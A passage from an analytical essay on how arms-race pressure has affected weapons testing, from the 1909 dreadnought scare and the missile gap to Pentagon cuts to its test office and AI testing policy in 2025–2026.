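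Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get a bigger budget. Seligmann argues that it was sincere. McKenna had built his career on cutting spending and risked it by asking for more, and an internal navy document from 1913 still treated the early contracts as fact. But the Admiralty could be sincere and still choose its sources badly. It was wary of one informant because he managed an arms company that would profit from new orders, yet it relied on Dawson, whose company also stood to profit. Seligmann thinks it trusted Dawson because he was a former naval officer.

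McKenna also changed his justification for the order without changing the order itself. He publicly amended his forecast two weeks after making it, and in July he supported the four extra ships by pointing to Italian and Austro-Hungarian building plans. In February 1911 a member of Parliament asked why Britain had still ordered enough ships to have 20 dreadnoughts in 1912 instead of 16, and McKenna put off his answer to a later debate, according to Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament. Sixteen would have been plenty against ten. Four of the eight new ships did not join the fleet until after the spring of 1912, so the order was too late for the danger that had prompted it.

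McKenna also gave Parliament figures, printed in Hansard, for spending on new warships and their armaments. The last two rows were forecasts at the time.

| Year | Britain, £ million | Germany, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1904–05 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 1906–07 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 1909–10 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 1910–11 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
| 1911–12 | 17.6 | 11.7 |

Supporters of matching can point to the first three rows. Britain cut its spending by about a third over four years, but Germany raised its own by about 80 per cent instead of following. In the later rows, British spending doubled in three years and German spending rose by half, but it is harder to tell how far the two countries were reacting to each other. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) notes that a German law of 1908 had already set a rate of four large ships a year for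 the next four years. Germany would probably have spent much of the extra money even if Britain had ordered only four ships.

The scare's clearest effects were in Britain, where the government raised taxes to pay for the ships and caused a constitutional crisis. In 1912 Germany passed another naval law, and talks on limiting the fleets failed because neither government would accept terms that left it worse off. Britain still won the race comfortably, entering the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction, against Germany's 26. Matching a rival can therefore work for the richer side even when it is based on a bad forecast. According to 1914-1918-online, the race did not cause the decision to go to war, but the distrust it created left less room for diplomacy.

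### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. According to the National Park Service, journalists and intelligence analysts were claiming within months that Soviet missiles could outnumber American ones by as much as 16 to one by 1960. The table shows how official estimates of the Soviet force changed.

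| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Forecast for |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| 1960, Air Force view | About 200 | Mid-1961 |
| 1960, Army and Navy view | About 50 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | The time of the estimate |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four. The February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high, even though it looked less than 18 months ahead. The British estimate of 17 dreadnoughts in 1909 was only 70 per cent too high. Shipyards are large and their locations were well known, whereas American analysts had to search a closed country for launch sites that might not exist.

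The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that analysts decided not to treat a lack of evidence for Soviet missile bases as evidence that there were none. That was reasonable, because their cameras had covered little of the country. But they then assumed a large and steady build-up, because the Soviet Union seemed capable of one and had good reason to want it. The Soviet leaders had probably decided in 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and to wait for a better model. Sherman Kent, who led the drafting of the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too serious to leave them out.

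Self-interest influenced the estimates too. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the armed services expected the figures to affect their shares of the budget. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a large missile threat, gave the highest estimate, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Even the lowest was more than ten times too high, so a planner could not have arrived at the right number by discounting the Air Force's estimate or averaging the services' estimates.

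Satellite photographs eventually corrected the figures. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, returned its first photographs in August 1960, and by the next summer it had shown that many suspected sites had no missiles. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* had reported forecasts of 400 to 500 missiles for mid-1963. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the estimate of September 1961, which forecast 75 to 125 launchers for the same date. The Air Force disagreed with this lower forecast and estimated that the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers.

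By then the United States was well ahead. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says it had an operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on duty. Bird and Bird write that Soviet successes in 1957 led the United States to fund or speed up about a dozen strategic weapon programmes at once. In early 1961 Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported plans for 500 Minuteman missiles, and for nine submarines carrying 144 Polaris missiles by the end of 1963. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines with 656 missiles.

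Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, later said that the decision to build these forces was "necessitated by a lack of accurate information", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The false forecast helped start the build-up, but it can't be the whole explanation. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the satellites confirmed this within months, yet plans for Minuteman still doubled. The Air Force had wanted several thousand missiles, some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough, and 1,000 was partly a compromise between them.

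The Soviet Union did respond, although historians disagree about how much of its buildup was due to the American missiles. In 1962 it sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, a quick way to threaten more American cities while it had few ICBMs. It then built ICBMs throughout the 1960s and overtook the American total around 1970. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBM launchers, so at least part of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

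### Two Soviet programmes in a hurry

While Americans worried about a Soviet lead, Soviet leaders knew they were behind. They hoped to close the gap with the R-16, a missile that was easier to deploy than their first ICBM. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, wanted the R-16 to make its first test flight before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the 1917 revolution.

On 23 October, after crews had fuelled the missile at the test range in Kazakhstan, an electrical fault damaged part of the fuel system and propellant began to leak. Safe practice was to drain the tanks and take the missile off the pad before repairing it. But the propellants were so corrosive that the missile would then have needed a long overhaul and probably missed the anniversary. The officials in charge chose to repair it on the pad with its tanks full.

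The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, a timing device in the wrong position started the second-stage engine, and its flame burned through the full tanks below. Most estimates of the death toll range from about 75 to 125. The dead included Nedelin, who had been sitting close to the pad to hurry the work along. The Soviet press reported that he had died in a plane crash, and the government did not publicly acknowledge the disaster until 1989.

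The Soviet Union started the R-16 programme because of the American lead, but set the deadline to meet a domestic holiday. Flying the missile in early rather than late November would not have changed the military balance. The delay after the accident was fairly short. The R-16 first flew in February 1961, and the first units went on duty that November, earlier than American analysts had thought most likely. The disaster is therefore strong evidence that rushing can make testing dangerous, but weaker evidence that it leaves troops with a weapon that doesn't work.

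The submarine K-19 is a closer match for that second danger, because it went to sea without a backup cooling system for its reactors. It was the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine to carry ballistic missiles, and the navy accepted it in November 1960, less than a year after the United States commissioned its first Polaris submarine. On 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, one of its two reactors lost its cooling water, and the crew had to weld together a backup system from spare pipes next to the reactor. Eight of the men died of radiation sickness within about three weeks.

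Nikolai Zateyev, the captain, blamed the pressure to catch up with the Americans. He recalled poor workmanship and said the submarine had entered service despite problems during trials. Investigators have also suspected a careless weld and a pressure test that overloaded the pipes. It is hard to tell how much of the fault was due to hurry, because crews looking back on a disaster tend to emphasise whatever seemed wrong beforehand, and Soviet yards had quality problems on other vessels too.

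American nuclear submarines of the time were built in the same race, to similar deadlines, but none had a reactor accident on the scale of K-19's. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval reactor programme, had unusual power to reject equipment and dismiss officers. The two countries also differed in their industries and secrecy, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the pressure of a race does less damage when someone has the authority to stop work. K-19 also failed to close the gap in capability, since it carried three missiles and had to surface to fire them, while a Polaris submarine could launch 16 from under water.

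### Missile defence in 2004

In July 1998 an expert commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned Congress that North Korea could build a missile capable of reaching the United States within about five years of deciding to. North Korea fired a rocket over Japan the following month. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a defence against such missiles as soon as technologically possible. George W. Bush promised one in his 2000 campaign and, after winning, appointed Rumsfeld defense secretary.

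In December 2002 Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding interceptors in 2004. In a flight test six days earlier, the part of the interceptor that is supposed to hit the warhead had failed to separate from its rocket. The Pentagon had exempted the programme from many of its normal purchasing rules, and it called the first site, in Alaska, a "test bed" that could also defend the country. This let the Pentagon put interceptors into silos before operational testing.

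Workers lowered the first interceptor into its silo in July 2004, less than four months before the presidential election. Nobody had yet tried to hit a target with that combination of rocket and kill vehicle. The interceptor failed to leave the ground in tests in December 2004 and February 2005, once because of a software fault and once because of a problem with the silo equipment. The fielded design first hit a target in September 2006.

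The Pentagon then did the same with a newer kill vehicle, which it began delivering in 2008. Both intercept tests in 2010 failed. The GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of flight-testing the design to show that it worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. The first successful intercept came in June 2014, roughly six years after deliveries began.

Bush had a real rival in mind, but the threat developed more slowly than the commission had feared. North Korea first tested a missile with intercontinental range in July 2017, so in hindsight the Pentagon had years to test the system before fielding it. Critics said Bush chose the 2004 date because of the election. The timing is consistent with that, but a president acting only on the five-year warning would have chosen a similar date.

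Defenders of the decision argued that a few unproven interceptors were better than none, and that crews would learn by operating them. This argument is fair if leaders treat the system as unproven, but an untested defence becomes more dangerous if a president trusts it and therefore takes greater risks in a crisis. The programme also worried other countries. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences, although the weapons were designed for use against a much larger system than the one in Alaska.

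### Safety devices during the Cold War

The same arms race also produced better safeguards. In December 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. At one base, a single young American sentry was the only guard between the foreign pilots and the bombs. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, were already working on coded locks, later called permissive action links, that would prevent anyone without the code from arming a bomb.

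In June 1962, John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, although some officers objected that a lock might fail or waste time in a war. That December, a senior Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The locks were meant to protect the United States against theft and misuse of its weapons, and it lost nothing if the Soviet Union did the same.

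The locks also cost little compared with the weapons and did not reduce their number, so adopting them required much less sacrifice than a year of extra tests. Even so, American submarine missiles had no coded locks during the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the codes for Minuteman missiles were all zeros until 1977. The Air Force disputed this.

Protection against accidents came more slowly. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a Sandia engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia developed a much safer electrical design, which entered the stockpile in 1977, but the services often preferred to buy new weapons rather than refit old ones. In 1990 the Pentagon was still removing a nuclear missile from bombers on alert because of concerns about what a fire might do to it.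 Safety improved during the race, but some known dangers remained for more than a decade after engineers found a solution.

### Fast programmes that worked

Some of the most successful weapons of the Second World War were built under far greater pressure than any current drone programme. In 1940, American scientists began work on the proximity fuze, a tiny radio that exploded an anti-aircraft shell near its target. The Navy moved towards mass production in 1942 after about half of the fuzes in a trial worked, and ships were using them in battle by January 1943. That failure rate would be unacceptable for a missile interceptor, but shells were cheap and gunners fired many of them. Engineers kept test-firing samples from new batches and added safety switches to protect gun crews.

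The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was similarly selective. Despite their hurry, its scientists took the time to test their plutonium design in New Mexico in July 1945 because they were unsure whether it would work. They were confident in the simpler uranium design and had too little uranium to spare for a full test, so its first nuclear explosion was over Hiroshima.

The project also shows that a weapons programme can continue after its original justification is gone. Its founders feared a German atomic bomb, but by late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Work continued at full speed, and the war with Japan gave officials another reason to finish. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany was not close to having a bomb.

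Polaris is the best peacetime example. After Sputnik, the Navy brought forward its first missile submarine by about three years, and the submarine began its first patrol in November 1960. Managers saved time by accepting a shorter range for the first missile and improving it in later versions. But one version of the warhead entered service with a hidden fault. Its mechanical safety device could jam, and by the mid-1960s inspections suggested that a large majority of these warheads might have failed to explode. Hurry was only part of the cause, because a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 had also limited the checks on the design. The submarines deterred an attack without firing their missiles in war, so combat could not reveal the fault.

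Weapons developed without time pressure can also be poorly tested. The US Navy developed its Mark 14 torpedo over years of peace and almost never fired one with a live warhead, largely to save money. When the US entered the war in 1941, the torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or hit ships without exploding. Submarine crews reported these problems within weeks, but the bureau responsible for the torpedo blamed the crews, and the Navy took almost two years to correct all the main faults.

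### Comparing many programmes

Historians remember the R-16 missile because it exploded, and they write much less about missiles that skipped a test and then worked. If, for example, 10 of the 15 best-known weapon failures came from rushed programmes, rushing might have doubled the risk of failure, or rushed programmes might have been twice as common as others. To tell which, a researcher would have to count every programme, including those that went well. No such count compares programmes that had a rival with similar ones that did not, and during the Cold War almost every major weapon had a rival.

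The F-35 fighter is the largest example of concurrency, or production before testing ends. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 of the aircraft for $57.8 billion before it finished developmental flight testing. The Pentagon expected to spend about $1.7 billion repairing faults in aircraft it had already bought. That is about 3 per cent of the $57.8 billion, which might be a reasonable price for getting fighters sooner, but it excludes delays and the missions the aircraft could not fly in the meantime.

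Comparisons across programmes give less support to the critics than individual audits do. In 2011 Birchler, Christle and Groo, analysts at the research organisation CNA, measured the share of each programme's development funding that fell in years when the Pentagon was also buying the weapon. This overlap did not predict cost growth by itself, and costs grew more in programmes with an overlap below 30 per cent than in those with more. This may be because managers allow more overlap when a design already looks sound, which would leave the riskiest designs in the low-overlap group. The study measured cost, which is a poor guide to whether a weapon is safe to use.

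Better evidence suggests that cutting tests would save little time. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 67 delayed major programmes. Testing had revealed problems with the weapon's performance in 56 of them, while difficulties in carrying out the tests had contributed to delays in only eight. The Pentagon's test office helped write the review and had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because cancelling a test leaves the fault in the weapon, and troops may discover it later.

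These records mostly concern hardware, which is expensive to change once deployed. Software is cheaper to correct, so fielding an unfinished version can be more sensible, at least if the correction arrives before the fault matters. The correction came too late for one Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. The Army had adapted Patriot, originally designed to shoot down aircraft, for use against Iraqi Scud missiles, and it updated the software repeatedly during the war. A small rounding error made the system's clock drift further the longer it ran. Israeli users reported the problem on 11 February, and programmers had a fix within days.

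The Army also warned its units that very long running times could cause errors, but did not say how long was too long. On 25 February the battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by a third of a second, so the battery looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky and did not fire. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO found that the corrected software reached the battery the next day.

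## Changes to testing offices and review rules since 2023

In January 2023 the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and kept both senior reviews. Since then it has cut staff at its independent test office, told officials to remove "blockers" that include testing, and started to set up a command that may test its own drones. Orders and staffing figures are public, but most of the discussions behind them are not, so the motives for these changes are harder to document than the changes themselves.

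### The cut to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed seven days to send dismissal notices and end contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention China or any other rival.

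The size of the cut depends on the starting point. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, so a target of 45 would roughly halve it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts, 20 of them vacant. By that count, the order abolished about three-quarters of the civilian posts. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show that the office later regained some of them.

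| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May 2025 is 37 short of 126, probably because the GAO's table leaves out two directorates the office closed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), one of them covered policy, strategic initiatives and emerging technologies. Its closure may matter most for AI, although other units may have taken over some of its work.

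The office also oversees fewer weapons. Its oversight list held 237 to 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell by 35 per cent to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended early, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. In other cases, the office decided its oversight was no longer necessary. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, counts 99 removals, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

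Although its list of programmes got shorter, the office had almost four programmes per civilian post in early 2026, up from about two before the cut. Staff told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to much of their test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Military Times reports a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors. This is a serious gap for drones, because testers who know little about jamming may leave it out of a test or make it too easy to overcome.

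Many newer weapons take a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to watch more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Staff feared that the armed services would use this route to avoid operational tests and the live-fire tests that show how well a system survives damage. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes.

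The office also replaced its deputy directors with lower-ranking staff, who do the work alongside their existing jobs. The deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them when they disagreed with a service about a weapon. The director told the GAO that he was trying to upgrade the posts. The office can still refuse a test plan, but a junior official may find it harder to do so against a general's wishes.

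The GAO concluded that the cut had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" faults, but did not identify any that already had. Auditors would struggle to find one, because an undocumented fault may go unnoticed until the weapon fails.

Congress has tried to limit the damage. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, according to an August letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026). The members complained that the Pentagon had still not justified the cut. Congress had also asked for a report on the cut's effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending act, but Military Times found that it had not arrived by May. The House version of the 2027 defence policy bill also has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the legislation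 tracker Bill Sponsor.

### What the office has found since

Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, told USNI News that 30 people could not do all its work, "especially the annual report" (quoted by CBS News). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still came out in March 2026. By the end of July, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the August letter, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare one year with the next.

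The report shows little sign of a sudden collapse in testing. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, and described this as comparable to the previous nine years. It approved 87 test plans. It rejected one test plan and one programme's overall test strategy, both for a lack of resources to check that simulations were accurate.

The weapons themselves did worse than usual on two of the office's three main measures.

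| Measure | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in combat conditions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable for use, including reliability and training | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive attack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These samples are small. If each system had the earlier 53 per cent chance of being effective, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective about a fifth of the time. Three or fewer suitable systems out of 13 would be rarer, at about 6 per cent. In any case, poor results show that testers were still finding and reporting faults. The lack of data is more worrying. In 10 of its 28 system reports, the office did not have enough data from early tests or early use for a full assessment. It also listed fielding systems before operational testing as one reason for inadequate tests.

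The report can't show the full effect of the cut, because fiscal 2025 began in October 2024 and Hegseth signed the order almost eight months later. Many of the tests in the report took place, or were well advanced, before the staff left. The fiscal 2026 report would be a better guide, if the Pentagon publishes it.

The office's reporting on AI is mostly about what it lacks. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, asks for staff who can integrate software and analyse data to measure the risks of AI systems. It also recommends ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, and simulations for testing autonomy. The office plans to study how recent staff cuts affect expertise in emerging technology. The report's summary does not give separate results for AI, so it doesn't show whether AI systems get less testing than missiles or ships.

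### Testing as a barrier

Hegseth extended the push for speed to the whole purchasing system in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech, according to Military Times. He meant that he would accept more failed or flawed purchases so that troops faced less danger from lacking new weapons, an approach that works only if someone finds the flaws before combat.

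In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and limits on data sharing, and told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Department of War had to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said he now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

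Eliminating a blocker to testing could mean either abolishing a test or giving testers faster access to a range. Hegseth also wants better simulation, which could make a shorter test just as thorough. However, he ordered monthly measures of how fast the lead AI projects deploy, as well as measures of their use and effect on missions, but no measures of error rates or reliability. A manager judged monthly on speed has a reason to cut whatever takes longest.

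The board cannot waive laws, so major programmes still need initial operational testing before full-rate production. It has more power to waive internal policy, which includes most rules about AI. Hegseth does not say whether the board may waive Directive 3000.09, which lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering, who set up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

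Hegseth made the 30-day deadline for new commercial models a "primary procurement criterion". The deadline is less of a concern for a chatbot that drafts emails than for software that recommends targets, but the memo doesn't distinguish between them, and a two-month evaluation would miss the deadline in either case. The Pentagon could meet it safely by releasing a model to office staff first and testing it longer before any use in combat.

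The law firm Holland & Knight expects the new bodies to shorten timelines for both testing and contracts. Its *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* also describes another January memo, which requires purchasing officials to set aside money from fiscal 2028 for rapid upgrades, in line with continuous testing. Regular funding could help fix faults that troops discover, provided that each fix is also tested.

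### Directive 3000.09 after the 2026 order

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set an early September deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. CSIS points out that the memorandum also requires a review every year, the first fixed schedule in the policy's history. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with AI, but they also give each administration and each new secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules.

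A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if its revision compressed testing, sped up fielding or limited human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Until the new text is public, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it does any of these things. The memorandum requires tests of AI systems for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

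There is no public record of a waiver either, but waivers might well stay secret. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. When a spokesperson said years ago that no weapon had needed a senior review, Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. Under a waiver provision listed in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress would receive the reason for each waiver and its expected length within 30 days. The provision allows a classified annex, so the public might still learn little.

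In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and says that rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The revision does not change any testing rule, and a Pentagon official said that people remain involved in critical decisions. But if officers come to expect such weapons, testers will have to answer harder questions about them with fewer staff.

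### Project Agincourt

Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set up AUTOWARCOM, the planned command for autonomous warfare. Hegseth created it on 30 September 2026 and named it after a battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. In a memo of 30 November, they set these dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

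- 4 December 2026 for guidance to the armed forces on implementation;
- 31 December 2026 for talks with Congress about the command's powers;
- 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander;
- 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary laws, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has. The timetable sets no date for finishing any test. According to the National Law Review, the Army has its own deadline of fiscal 2028 for speeding up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems.

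West and Strasiser want military units to try out new systems alongside the companies that make them. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They also promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper". This standard is demanding, and possibly better than a report on a few flights at a test range. But using combat as a test means that troops and people near the target bear the risk of any fault that earlier trials missed. The letter does not say when operational testing will start.

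The main concern is whether testers would be independent. According to the National Law Review, a Pentagon office for uncrewed systems is expected to handle developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, so the people who judge a drone would work for the organisation that has to deploy it. The Senate's draft defence policy bill would permit a similar command and give it "special test and evaluation authorities", according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). A PolicyRisk summary describes the command's leader as the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems.

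Such a commander would have mixed incentives. Success would depend partly on getting many drones to the troops, which is a reason to approve weak ones. But unlike an official who only buys drones, the commander would also have to send people into battle with them, and could drop a bad one without anyone else's approval. Much would depend on whether the Pentagon's test office keeps a role in these decisions. The Senate bill would also require a review process for autonomous weapons and AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

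The table applies the five measures of reduced review to the American changes. "Unclear" means that the public evidence supports no judgement.

| Change | Elapsed time | Test events | Conditions | Independence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test office cut, 2025 | Unclear | No drop shown so far | Weaker, from lost expertise | Weaker | Same legal powers, fewer programmes |
| AI memo, January 2026 | Pressure to shorten | Could rise with field trials | Unclear | Unclear | Weaker where no law applies |
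| Directive 3000.09 update | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Project Agincourt | Pressure to shorten | Could rise with unit trials | Could improve | Probably weaker | Depends on the commander |

The evidence of decline is clearest for the independence of testing. It is much weaker for the amount of testing, and the number of trials may even rise. The Pentagon has not stopped testing, but more trials would not address the concern about who runs them.

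### The dispute over continuous testing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is among the strongest critics. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, she and Sarah Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race has led people to accept lower safety thresholds. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft agree on a tolerable level of risk and must then show that a system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI developers have replaced these methods with vaguer ones of their own. The January memo partly supports their view, since it directs officials to accept "imperfect alignment" without setting a limit on the imperfection. But Directive 3000.09 had no numerical threshold in 2023 either, so it is hard to show that the Pentagon lowered one.

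Reformers answer that the old system tested the wrong things too late. Their complaints predate Hegseth. The Pentagon commissioned the study behind the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) under Joe Biden, partly to find ways to test faster. The Pentagon's first AI chief said in April 2025 that autonomous weapons would require overhauling testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The August letter to Hegseth also cites a GAO finding that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early. By then, the Pentagon had acted on none of the GAO's 13 recommendations.

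An earlier DOT&E report describes a policy that already required test planning to start at the same time as the programme, so the earlier rules were less backward than some reformers suggest. If testers still joined late, the cause may have been weak enforcement or a shortage of testers, and cutting the test office would make both worse.

Jake Steckler, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists testing among the obstacles that still slow the adoption of military AI. This counts against the claim that safeguards have collapsed, because testing would not cause delays if it had been abolished. But slow testing can still be inadequate, since a programme can wait months for a test range and then run too few trials.

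Continuous testing means collecting data throughout a system's life instead of relying on one large test before fielding. The case for it is strongest for learned software. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's USD(R&E), acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems. Continued use can reveal faults that a short test misses. If a fault appears in one flight in 100, a test of 30 flights has a 26 per cent chance of revealing it, while 200 flights by ordinary units have an 87 per cent chance.

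The advantage depends on good records. If units notice and report only one failure in five, their 200 flights have a 33 per cent chance of revealing the fault, little better than the 30 carefully watched ones. Neither set of flights would reveal a fault that appears only under a kind of jamming that no exercise includes. Continuous testing therefore needs instruments on the drones, specialists who can read the data, and someone willing to ground a popular system. The test office's annual report proposes built-in diagnostics for software, which would help with instrumentation, but the office's loss of staff leaves fewer specialists to read the data.

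The office also wants to merge tests by contractors, developers and the military, and to use contractors' data in its own assessments. This could save months of repeated flights, but it is risky because a company chooses the conditions of its own tests and earns more if the drone passes. An independent evaluator can reduce the risk by designing some of the tests in advance and getting all the raw data, including data from failed runs.

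Continuous testing is probably better than a single test for software that changes every month, but the software still needs to meet a minimum standard before troops depend on it. The Pentagon has ordered faster feedback but has not published such a standard for AI.

### Britain and China

Britain has also tried to buy military technology faster. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed signing contracts for some commercial products within three months and for upgrades within a year. These targets apply to contracts, so they don't necessarily shorten tests, but they leave less time to plan the tests.

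Britain's rules for military AI have become more detailed over the same period. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires parts of the ministry that use AI to appoint a senior officer responsible for it, assess ethical and safety risks, and keep checking systems after they enter service. Military lawyers separately carry out the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires, but the ministry does not routinely publish the results. Britain has therefore added written review requirements despite its sense of urgency about Russia, but the public can't easily check whether projects follow the directive.

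The Military Aviation Authority regulates the safety of British military aircraft independently of the people who operate and buy them, though Britain has no exact equivalent of the Pentagon's test office. The government set it up in 2010, after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry blamed an earlier period of cost cuts and reorganisation for weakening safety oversight. Competition with a rival did not cause those cuts, so safety oversight can weaken even without an arms race.

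Much less is known about China. New regulations that took effect in February 2022 provide for testing military equipment's performance, testing it in combat-like conditions and assessing it after it enters service, so the system resembles the American one on paper. China is bound by Article 36 but publishes no results of its weapons reviews, and it has no independent auditor like the GAO that reports on them publicly.

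China's military testing shows signs of weakness. In 2023 the department that oversees the military's equipment purchases and testing appealed for reports of corruption dating back to 2017. The Communist Party later expelled Li Shangfu, who had led the department for most of that period, for taking bribes. Bribery in purchasing gives officials a reason to pass poor equipment, though it does not prove that anyone falsified a test. Chinese defence writers have also published concerns about how to test AI. Nobody outside China can tell whether its military has shortened tests because of American progress, so an American official who assumes that China skips them is guessing.

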